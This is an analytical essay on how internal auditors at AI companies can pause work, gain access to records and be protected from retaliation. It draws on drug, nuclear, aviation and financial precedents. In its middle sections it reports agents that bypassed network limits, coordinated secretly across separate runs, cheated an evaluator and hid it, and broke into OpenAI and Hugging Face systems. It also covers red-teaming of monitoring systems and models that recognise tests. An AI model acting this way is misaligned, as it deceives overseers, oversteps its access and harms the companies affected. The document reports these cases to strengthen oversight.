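The power to stop work seems most reliable when the work cannot continue without someone's approval. A drug company's quality unit can block a batch by not signing, whereas a pilot has to interrupt a landing already under way. A launch constraint also blocked shuttle launches by default, but it failed because the project's manager could lift it. The approver should therefore be outside the project, as a drug factory's quality unit is outside production.

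Clear limits also help. The crosswind rule, like a laboratory test on a batch of tablets, left managers little room to argue, and stock exchanges use the same method when prices fall sharply. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time because share prices had fallen 7%. Nobody had to decide during a panic whether the fall was bad enough to stop trading. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about such rules, which people write while everyone is calm.

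Small, frequent stops are easier to call than rare, large ones. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to report a problem, and nobody may punish them for it. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem quickly. The worker only has to say that something looks wrong, which takes much less courage than halting a factory. An AI auditor could likewise begin with a pause of a few hours, for example while someone looks for missing logs, and extend it only if the search turns up something worrying.

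### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company can test a tablet against a written specification, but there is no agreed limit on how willing an AI model may be to deceive people. The drug evidence therefore supports a right to pause work over missing logs or a skipped test, because anyone can check those. It provides much less support for a right to pause a model that merely seems too dangerous. An auditor making that judgment would be closer to Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, who had worrying evidence but no accepted limit.

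An AI agent can send out data within minutes, before an auditor has read the first alert. Overseers in other industries have had more time. A quality unit can hold a suspect batch in a warehouse while it investigates, FINMA had years to deal with Credit Suisse, and the NRC's compromise over Davis-Besse was a matter of weeks. Human approval can still work at a planned step, such as giving a model to staff, but a model already in use needs automatic limits, more like those on a stock exchange.

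An AI company's competitors could keep working during a pause, so its executives would have a stronger reason to override the auditor than in most of this section's examples. A drug company that rejects a batch loses money, but its competitors have to follow the same law. NASA had no rival selling shuttle flights, and a trading halt stops every investor at once. A legal requirement that applied to every AI developer would weaken the executives' reason to override the auditor.

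Manufacturers can recall drugs or ground aircraft, though too late for anyone already harmed, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a model may be able to recognise a check and plan around it. The seals on Challenger's boosters could not change their behaviour when NASA inspected them. An auditor could therefore approve a model that passed every test only because it recognised them, an error that drug inspectors rarely have to consider.

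An auditor who pauses a training run for a day to check a strange result risks far less money than a regulator who closes a power station, because the run loses little progress and its chips can do other work. In this respect AI companies have an easier task than FirstEnergy, which could not shut down its reactor without losing electricity sales, or BP, which had to pay for its rig whether or not it was drilling.

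## What an auditor has to see

An auditor has to see a strange result before pausing a training run over it. The quality assurance staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had all the independence the law required, but they accepted the engineers' account of how clean the reactor lid was. An auditor at an AI company who relies on the training team's summaries could make the same mistake. Giving an auditor full access also increases the risk of leaks, so a company has good reasons to refuse some requests, but it can also use that risk as an excuse to refuse others.

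### What each record can answer

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might use into four levels. Structural information, such as organisation charts and safety policies, describes how the company is meant to work. Procedural information covers internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information includes incident records, test results and interviews with staff. Technical information means the logs, code and monitoring systems. It supports better assurance, but it would also do more damage if it reached people who would misuse it.

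In the earlier case, an auditor who saw only the first two levels would have found nothing wrong. The company had a monitoring policy and a sensible design for the monitoring system, but neither document would have shown that some machines had recorded nothing for nine days.

| What the auditor sees | Question it answers | Main cost of access |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Does a safeguard work as its design document describes? | Trade secrets could leak |
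| Training and agent logs | What did training reward, and what did the models do? | The logs are huge and may contain customers' data |
| Intermediate models, saved during training | When did a behaviour first appear? | Someone could steal a model |
| Monitoring coverage | Which activity does nobody watch? | A list of gaps would help an attacker |
| Compute records | Which jobs ran, and did anyone leave some out? | They reveal the company's research plans |
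| Incident reports | Has this happened before? | They could be used in a lawsuit |
| Decision records | Who accepted the risk, and what did they know? | They may contain legal advice |
| Private interviews | What do staff know that nobody wrote down? | They take up staff time, and a manager may guess who talked |

Compute records let an auditor check whether the other records are complete. If they show that agents ran on 400 machines and the logs come from only 391, the auditor knows that logs from nine machines are missing, even if no one discloses it.

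METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers another way to decide what to ask for. METR assessed whether AI agents inside several companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. An auditor can learn much about means by giving a model difficult tasks. Motive is harder to test, and records of the model's ordinary work may be better evidence than test results. Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, so an auditor with access only to the model cannot assess it.

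### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's engineers saw the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, about two months before an audit explained it. The fullest public assessment of the incident is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. The assessment draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR.

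Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

The network traffic alone could show only that something was making connections it should not have made. To find out why, someone had to compare the traffic with records of what the agents were doing across runs that were supposed to be unrelated. A person who read one run would probably have seen only part of a conversation. An auditor with access only to the network logs would have been no better off than the engineers were.

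The agents had also built themselves a message board. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service the agents had been using, but the agents built a new board within days of tests restarting. An auditor who checked only that the old board was gone would have closed the case too early.

Even investigators who knew what they were looking for had far more to read than they could manage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Semafor reports that about 700 agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face, and that the investigators found roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three had read only transcripts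 for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and a million tokens of ordinary English is longer than *War and Peace*. Auditors who have permission to see records therefore also need time and good search tools to make much use of them.

Anthropic had overlooked similar evidence. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. If each of the four had left one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them, and would have needed to read more than 22,000 for an even chance. Random samples work well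 for common problems, as in comprehension audits, but an auditor has to be able to search everything to find rare ones.

Anthropic ran its search only after hearing about OpenAI's problem, which supports the panel's observation that no single organisation sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. An internal auditor should therefore also see incident reports from other companies that are willing to share them.

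People disagree about what kind of failure this was. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that it was a failure of corporate oversight and object that the panel treats it mainly as a fault in the models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) accepts that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but calls the way companies train agents the more serious concern. An auditor who shared the panel's view would start with training records and the models' reasoning, while one who agreed with Tucker and colleagues would start with network settings, incident reports and the names of the people who saw the traffic in May. Nobody could have known in May which would matter more, so an auditor would have needed access to both.

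### Why testing the final model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research lists three limitations of testing a model at that point. First, some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. During that time, a model that worked against its developers could try to corrupt its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

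A model may recognise a test even when testing starts earlier, so Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for going beyond "black-box" tests, in which evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its answers.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims about subversion that Apollo later agreed to test at OpenAI. One claim is about what training rewarded, and another is about what the model did while staff were using it. Testing the finished model could not establish either claim, so an auditor would need the training tasks and scores for the first and the logs of internal use for the second.

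This is a convincing argument for access to training records and internal logs. Apollo recommends giving evaluators the same access as an employee, but it is less clear that they need that much. The best reason for such broad access is that outsiders often don't know which records to ask for, but might learn about them from informal conversations with engineers.

Tests of the finished model are still worth doing because they are cheap, expose few secrets, and cover what the public will use.

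Apollo also suggests that companies worried about their secrets could have an outsider review sensitive training records and report only the conclusion. It accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, though outsiders can apply what they learn at one company to the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that outside assessments can add to a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. An internal auditor is well placed to supply the knowledge that outsiders lack, provided that the training team can't decide what the auditor sees.

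### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research have tried out unusually deep access at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August. One person from METR and one from Redwood examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for signs that a model is acting against its developers' intentions. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

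The two researchers could see OpenAI's internal code and documents, the monitoring system's configuration, and the instructions given to the AI model at its centre. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety and security teams. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

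They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. A shorter public account came out in October, after OpenAI had redacted some details. This split was reasonable, because the staff fixing the system needed details that could also have helped an attacker. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR called the exercise a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency.

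Time limited the exercise more than secrecy did. Rein and Kaufman assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already changing it. Their public account appeared 93 days after that date, nearly as long as the usual gap between major models. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told METR it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated this claim. An internal auditor with a standing right of access could have gone back in September to check.

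Rein had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR (2026) described in March. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to its systems and made staff available for questions and feedback throughout. Within five months, two rival companies let the same outsider examine their monitoring, so either would find it hard to argue that its own internal auditor could not safely see as much.

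### Ways to limit access, and what they can hide

Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to control an auditor's access to sensitive material: sorting it into tiers, keeping it in a clean room (a secure environment from which auditors cannot take copies), and limiting how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. METR and Redwood's exercise combined something like a clean room with a time limit.

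Brundage and colleagues would link the depth of access to the level of assurance the auditor is expected to provide. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could read it and give the auditors a summary or an analysis.

All of these measures protect the company, but each could also keep an auditor from finding a problem.

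| Measure | What it protects against | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Auditors seeing secrets they don't need | The company puts awkward records in the top tier |
| Clean room | Copying | The company can see what the auditors are looking at |
| Limits on time and volume | Theft in bulk | Auditors can't search all the logs or return to check a repair |
| A few readers under a confidentiality agreement | Secrets spreading through the audit firm | Colleagues can't check the readers' conclusions |
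| AI summaries | People seeing the raw material | The summary leaves out the important part |

AI summaries need particular care when the material concerns AI misbehaviour. If a company's newest model summarised its own logs, the auditors would be relying on the system they were supposed to be checking. They could instead use a different developer's model and compare some of its summaries with the original logs. At least one auditor would need permission to read those logs.

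Auditors who use a clean room may also need to keep information from the people they audit. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may need to hide their test questions from the developer, because a developer who knows the questions can prepare a model for them. An internal auditor has a similar need when investigating a senior manager. If that manager's staff run the clean room, they can see which files the auditor opened and guess what the auditor suspects. The security team should keep the file access records, and managers under audit should not be able to read them.

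Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from showing auditors only what makes them look good. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming that the company had passed tests it chose itself. They could widen an audit if they found something unexpected, and they would protect their criteria from gaming. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one.

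These rules would have mattered a great deal in the earlier case, where the auditor needed to be free to check whether every machine was recording. If the audit plan had covered only whether the monitoring system raised an alert when it should, the auditor might have tested 20 machines that were recording properly and given the system a clean report.

### Leaks, lawyers and lost time

Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues cite these disclosures as evidence that a company can share secrets under controlled terms. The comparison is fair for documents and code, but less so for a frontier model, which is unusually attractive to thieves and which they could start using immediately.

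An auditor hardly ever needs a copy of a model. To find out when a behaviour first appeared, the auditor can run the intermediate models on the company's own machines and take away only the results. The auditor's account is a greater danger. If it could open everything, an attacker who took it over would gain far more than from an engineer's account, because most engineers can see only part of the company's work. The company can reduce this risk by opening each set of records only for the audit that needs it, but the auditor should still be entitled to that access without the audited team's consent.

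Logs may contain customers' conversations and employees' private messages. Software can remove most names before an auditor reads them, and the auditor can record a reason whenever they need to see the original. In interviews, an engineer may speak freely only if the company doesn't find out what they said, so the notes should stay with the audit team, and no manager or escort should be in the room.

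Legal privilege, which lets a company keep its lawyers' advice out of court, is the most legitimate reason for refusing an auditor's request. In the United States, a company that shows this advice to an outsider may lose the privilege, although sharing it with an employee who needs it for their work is usually safer. But a company could abuse privilege by having its lawyers run every incident investigation and then declaring the whole file confidential. Privilege generally protects what people told the lawyers and what the lawyers advised, not the underlying facts, so the auditor should still get the logs and be able to interview the people involved.

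Access also takes up staff time, though probably less than companies fear. If each of the dozen or so interviews at OpenAI lasted two hours, they took about 24 hours. A full-time escort would have worked about 16 days over the same three weeks. An internal auditor needs no escort, and automated access to logs can save engineers from collecting them for every request.

These drawbacks are good reasons to control how an auditor sees material and whether the auditor can take it away, but they seldom justify withholding it from an internal auditor, except for some legal advice.

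### A log of refused requests

A board can't easily tell whether an auditor actually gets access. The audit charter may promise access to everything, and the head of research may sincerely believe the auditor has it, while requests go unanswered for weeks. Directors could see whether this was happening if the auditor kept a log of every request. The log would include the requests the company granted, so that directors could judge how common refusals were.

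Suppose that the auditor who found the missing logs makes four more requests while investigating how the gap arose.

| Request | Question | Answer and reason | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs from every machine for 90 days | Were there other gaps? | Head of infrastructure granted it in two days | None |
| A list of all jobs on the company's chips | Did any team run the model without approval? | Head of research offered only the largest jobs, because the others reveal research plans | The auditor can't rule out small unapproved jobs |
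| Private interviews with four engineers | Did anyone notice the gap earlier? | Head of research refused unless a manager attends, to save time | The engineers may hold back |
| Lawyers' advice on the gap | Did the company consider telling a regulator? | General counsel refused, citing legal privilege | Small, because the auditor has the facts from other records |

The company has fully granted only one of the four requests, but the board doesn't need to worry equally about the other three. The general counsel's refusal is reasonable. The head of research could protect the research plans by letting the auditor read the full list in a clean room. The most worrying answer is the condition that a manager be present at the interviews, because this would not save any time.

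When a team refuses to show an auditor material, the refusal should have an expiry date, because a reason such as "security repair in progress" may be sound at first but no longer hold three months later. The time limits that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for withholding material from the public would also work for refusals to auditors.

The log should also count a request as refused if the team has not replied within, say, two working days. The request would then go to an executive outside the team and, if still unsettled after another three days, to the chair of the board committee. Urgent requests would need much shorter deadlines, since the auditor in the earlier case had less than two days before the rollout.

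Directors could easily misread the totals. An auditor who got 98 of 100 requests could still have been refused records about the only model that mattered. An auditor with no refusals may have stopped asking for anything difficult. To check for this, directors could compare the log with the kinds of record in the first table and ask about gaps, such as a year without any requests for compute records. An auditor could also pad the log with pointless requests to make a team look obstructive, so each entry should include what the auditor wants to find out from the record.

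A log of refusals would not show that a team had handed over incomplete records and called them complete. The auditor has to catch this by comparing sources, as with the 400 machines and the 391 logs. Where possible, the auditor should also retrieve records directly from the company's systems, so that the team can't choose which ones to send.

Inspectors general, who investigate American federal agencies from the inside, already tell Congress when their agencies restrict or delay access. Transluce's plan to publish OpenAI's answers to its requests serves a similar purpose. In the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI over Apollo's narrowed assignment, a log would show OpenAI's directors which requests the company had turned down and when, so they wouldn't have to choose between the two sides' accounts.

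A refusal should also affect the decision that the missing record was meant to inform. If the head of research had refused to hand over the monitoring logs on Wednesday, the auditor could not have known whether the machines were recording. That alone should have delayed Friday's rollout until someone produced the logs or the chief executive signed an override.

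## Whether auditors can be protected from retaliation

An auditor who logs refused requests gives the head of research another reason to want them replaced. A company can make its auditor hard to dismiss, or it can leave the auditor to sue after being dismissed. American law relies mostly on lawsuits, which protect AI auditors poorly because the main statutes cover reports of fraud and other lawbreaking more readily than reports of danger, and some give less protection to people whose job is to find problems.

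### When finding fault is the job

Most whistleblower laws are written for employees who report problems outside their normal work. If an engineer writes to a regulator and loses their job a week later, a court can easily suspect a connection. But an internal auditor criticises managers every month, so almost any dismissal will follow a critical report. The company can then say that the report was routine and nobody resented it.

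Some courts have refused to protect reports that employees make as part of their jobs. In McKenzie v. Renberg's (1996), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a personnel director who had warned her company about unpaid overtime, because such warnings were part of her job. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, but they can make much the same argument under other laws.

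In the 1980s, US courts were divided over whether the law protected nuclear workers who reported safety problems only to their employer. Charles Atchison, a quality inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, lost his job after reporting construction faults internally. In 1984 an appeals court ruled that the law protected only people who had contacted the government. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in 1992 Congress extended the law to reports made to an employer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, now bars a plant from penalising employees who raise safety concerns with the company or the regulator. The commission can fine a plant that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its operating licence, a kind of licence AI companies do not have. Employees can separately ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay.

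Congress has given the government's own investigators less protection than most other federal employees, who need only show that a report contributed to a penalty. Since 2017, employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing have had to prove that a manager acted in reprisal, if they made the report in the normal course of their duties.

A statute can avoid the problem with a few words that expressly cover reports employees make as part of their job duties. The federal law on reporting money laundering, which Congress rewrote in 2021, does this. So does California's general whistleblower law, which matters more here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. California's AI law, SB 53, goes further and reserves its strongest protection for people whose job is to manage catastrophic risk.

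| Law | Does a report made as part of the job count? | Main gap for an auditor at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Usually | Covers fraud, mostly at listed companies |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Only if the auditor also reports to the securities regulator | A report to the board alone is not enough |
| Nuclear safety law and 10 CFR 50.7 | Yes | Covers only the nuclear industry |
| Federal employees' law | Yes, but investigators have more to prove | Covers only government staff |
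| California's general law | Yes | The auditor must reasonably believe that someone broke a law or regulation |

### Laws written for fraud

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, to anyone at the company with authority to investigate, or to the government. In Robinson v. Morgan Stanley (2010), a case brought by an internal auditor, the Labor Department's review board held that the act covers reports even when they are part of the employee's job. An auditor who reported nine days of missing logs at a listed AI company would still have to connect the gap with fraud, perhaps by showing that the company had told investors it monitored every machine.

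Few employees won their cases in the act's early years. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators who had helped to write the act complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees in Lawson v. FMR (2014). Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases decided at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Those figures exclude settlements and predate several rulings that favoured employees, so they probably understate an auditor's chances today.

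The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money (double back pay) and at least six years to sue. But in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president, had reported suspected violations to senior managers, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. Professional standards tell internal auditors to go to management first and then to the board, but an auditor who follows that order has no protection under Dodd-Frank while doing so.

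Auditors who do get to court have had less to prove since Murray v. UBS Securities (2024). Trevor Murray published independent research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, which fired him in 2012 after he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employee must show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps auditors a great deal, because a company rarely writes down that it fired someone over a finding. But in February 2025 an appeals court threw out Murray's jury award of about $900,000 for a second time, over the wording of the judge's instructions to the jury, and ordered a new trial.

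The SEC also pays people whose information leads to large penalties, usually 10–30% of the money it collects. It generally excludes internal auditors and compliance staff, so that they fix problems inside the company instead of holding them back for a reward. An auditor can qualify if disclosure is needed to prevent substantial harm to investors, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since the auditor reported the problem to the audit committee or another senior person. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit duties whose company had done nothing in that time. The waiting period makes some sense for accounting fraud, but an AI company could release its next major model before the 120 days are over.

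Another federal law, cited by Gitau and colleagues, may cover AI companies that sell to the government. It protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court might have to decide whether the danger must involve the government's contract.

### How often auditors come under pressure

For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Fifty-five percent said they had been told at least once to drop or change an important finding. Forty-nine percent had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Almost a third had been asked to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or get back at someone else.

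The survey asked about whole careers, and auditors who had experienced pressure may have been more willing to answer. Some of the disputed findings may also have been wrong. Still, the survey suggests that most pressure on auditors happens long before anyone mentions dismissal. This is a problem for laws that require a clear penalty, because an auditor who softens a finding keeps the job and has nothing to sue over.

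The best-known evidence on what happens to employees who speak up is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result. The 82% figure is based on a few dozen cases at most and on the employees' own accounts, and it leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous. Sarbanes-Oxley came into force only near the end of the period.

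Later surveys are hard to interpret. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 79% of American employees who reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Actual retaliation is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years, so some of the rise probably comes from changes in who answered and what they counted as retaliation, which can include being ignored by colleagues.

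Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied what employees did rather than how they said they felt. They found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after their state raised unemployment benefits. The benefits did not stop retaliation, but they made losing a job less frightening. This is a reason to give auditors guaranteed pay rather than a right to sue for it. The amounts at stake at AI companies are much larger than unemployment benefits, but the principle should be the same.

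### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. None was an internal auditor, but two had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it.

In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke company policy on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. The table lists the reasons OpenAI gave them, according to their posts on X, and their answers.

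| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
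| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal. She reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say the company never raised it with them.

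OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

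More specific allegations came out later in October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three employees of passing details of model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in alongside METR. OpenAI reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found that they had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. If so, the best evidence may no longer exist, which could leave OpenAI unable to show what the employees sent and the employees unable to show that it was harmless.

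On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and Mowshowitz notes that it chose METR as one of its embedded assessors in November. The effect on employees is harder to measure. An engineer who has read both accounts still can't tell which messages to an outside evaluator could get them fired. OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, which include clear written rules on working with outside safety groups. Publishing those rules would help employees whichever account is right.

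OpenAI has had similar disputes before. It dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO, a radio station in North Dakota, reports that the company cited sex discrimination against a colleague, and that the executive called the allegation "absolutely false". A few disputed dismissals at a large company don't establish retaliation, but they show how little an outsider can learn when the company investigates the complaint, makes the decision and keeps the evidence.

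### What happened to the inspectors general

America's inspectors general are a good test of how far a statute can protect an auditor. Congress created the modern system in 1978, and more than 70 federal bodies now have an inspector general. Inspectors general can read nearly all of their agency's records, demand documents from outsiders, hire staff and report directly to Congress. They cannot stop a programme, so their powers are close to those of an internal auditor under the three lines model.

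The president can remove the inspectors general of the largest agencies but must give Congress 30 days' notice. After President Trump removed several in 2020, Congress tightened the law in 2022 to require that the notice include detailed reasons specific to each removal. Many people would want roughly these protections for an auditor at an AI company.

On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect, in emails that cited "changing priorities". Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. In February the White House dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after his office warned that a freeze on foreign aid had put $489 million of food at risk of spoiling or being diverted.

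Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the president had broken the law by removing them without notice or reasons. But she declined to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later.

The ruling exposes a weakness that a company could easily copy. Requiring notice and reasons only delays a superior who is determined to dismiss an auditor, and it does not even do that if the dismissal stands when the superior ignores the requirement. An AI company's rules should void any dismissal the board has not approved, and should continue the auditor's pay and authority until the board has voted.

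A company's board can give auditors stronger protection from dismissal than Congress can give federal officials. The Constitution limits how far Congress can restrict the president's power to remove officials, but a chief executive answers to the board, which can reserve for itself the decision to fire an auditor. This protection is weaker if the chief executive controls the board or can replace its members. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 left the board within days.

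### Protecting the job before anyone threatens it

A lawsuit comes too late to help with the work the auditor was worried about. In 2005 Anthony Menendez, who worked on accounting policy at the oil services company Halliburton, reported concerns about its accounts to the SEC and then confidentially to the audit committee. An internal email revealed his name, and colleagues began to avoid him. He eventually won $30,000, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2014.

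Protections that apply beforehand are cheaper to use, because the auditor doesn't have to prove anyone's motives.

| Protection | What it can prevent or repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Before harm:* only independent directors can dismiss the head of audit | A manager firing the auditor over a finding | The directors may side with the chief executive |
| *Before harm:* one fixed term of four or five years | A threat not to renew the contract | The company may be stuck with a weak auditor |
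| *Before harm:* pay set by the board, in cash | Bonus cuts, and the auditor losing money when a pause hurts the share price | Good candidates may prefer shares |
| *Before harm:* access continues until the board decides | Managers ending an inquiry without dismissing anyone | Someone who really is leaking could keep copying files |
| *After harm:* reinstatement | Permanent loss of the job | The training run or release is long finished |
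| *After harm:* back pay and damages | Some of the lost income | The case may take years, and shares may not count |

Pay in shares is a large part of why auditors at AI companies are hard to compensate for retaliation. Suppose a company fires an auditor who earns $400,000 a year in salary and another $400,000 a year in shares, and the retaliation case takes three years. The auditor has lost $2.4 million, ignoring any other earnings. According to Gitau and colleagues, the case law is unsettled on shares that an employee has not yet fully earned, so a court might count only the salary and award $1.2 million. Paying the auditor entirely in cash would avoid the dispute over shares. The company could also put a year or two of salary in a separate account at the start, payable to the auditor if the board removes them without proving misconduct.

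These terms usually protect only the head of audit, although junior auditors do most of the interviews and read most of the logs. A manager who can't retaliate against the head may still be able to block a junior auditor's next job elsewhere in the company. The head of audit should decide junior auditors' pay and dismissal, and the board committee should hear about any auditor who leaves within six months of an important finding. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that staff on a hypothetical government project who disagree with a safety decision could have a surrogate argue their case without naming them. That could work for a junior auditor who thinks the head has dropped a finding too easily, but it would do little for the head, whose name is on every report.

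Contracts can do little to help an auditor find another job in such a small industry. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the others may not hire an auditor known for stopping a release. Fixed pay at least gives the auditor time to look for work.

### Poor auditors and real leaks

A fair objection is that strong protection could leave a company with an auditor who misses serious problems, pauses work for trivial reasons or can't keep a secret. Under the nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.7, a company can still dismiss an employee who has raised a safety concern, as long as its reasons are legitimate.

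Legal tests for whether an employee was punished for a legitimate reason work less well for auditors than for other staff. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when a penalty comes within 90 days of a report, and California already has a similar presumption for many workplace complaints. If an engineer reports one problem in ten years and is punished soon after, the timing suggests retaliation. But an auditor who issues a finding every month is always within 90 days of one, so the presumption would cover every dismissal, including one for neglecting the job. A company can deal with poor performance more fairly by having outsiders review the audit team's work regularly, on dates the board fixed in advance. A bad review is easier to trust if it was already scheduled than if a manager requested it the week after an auditor paused work.

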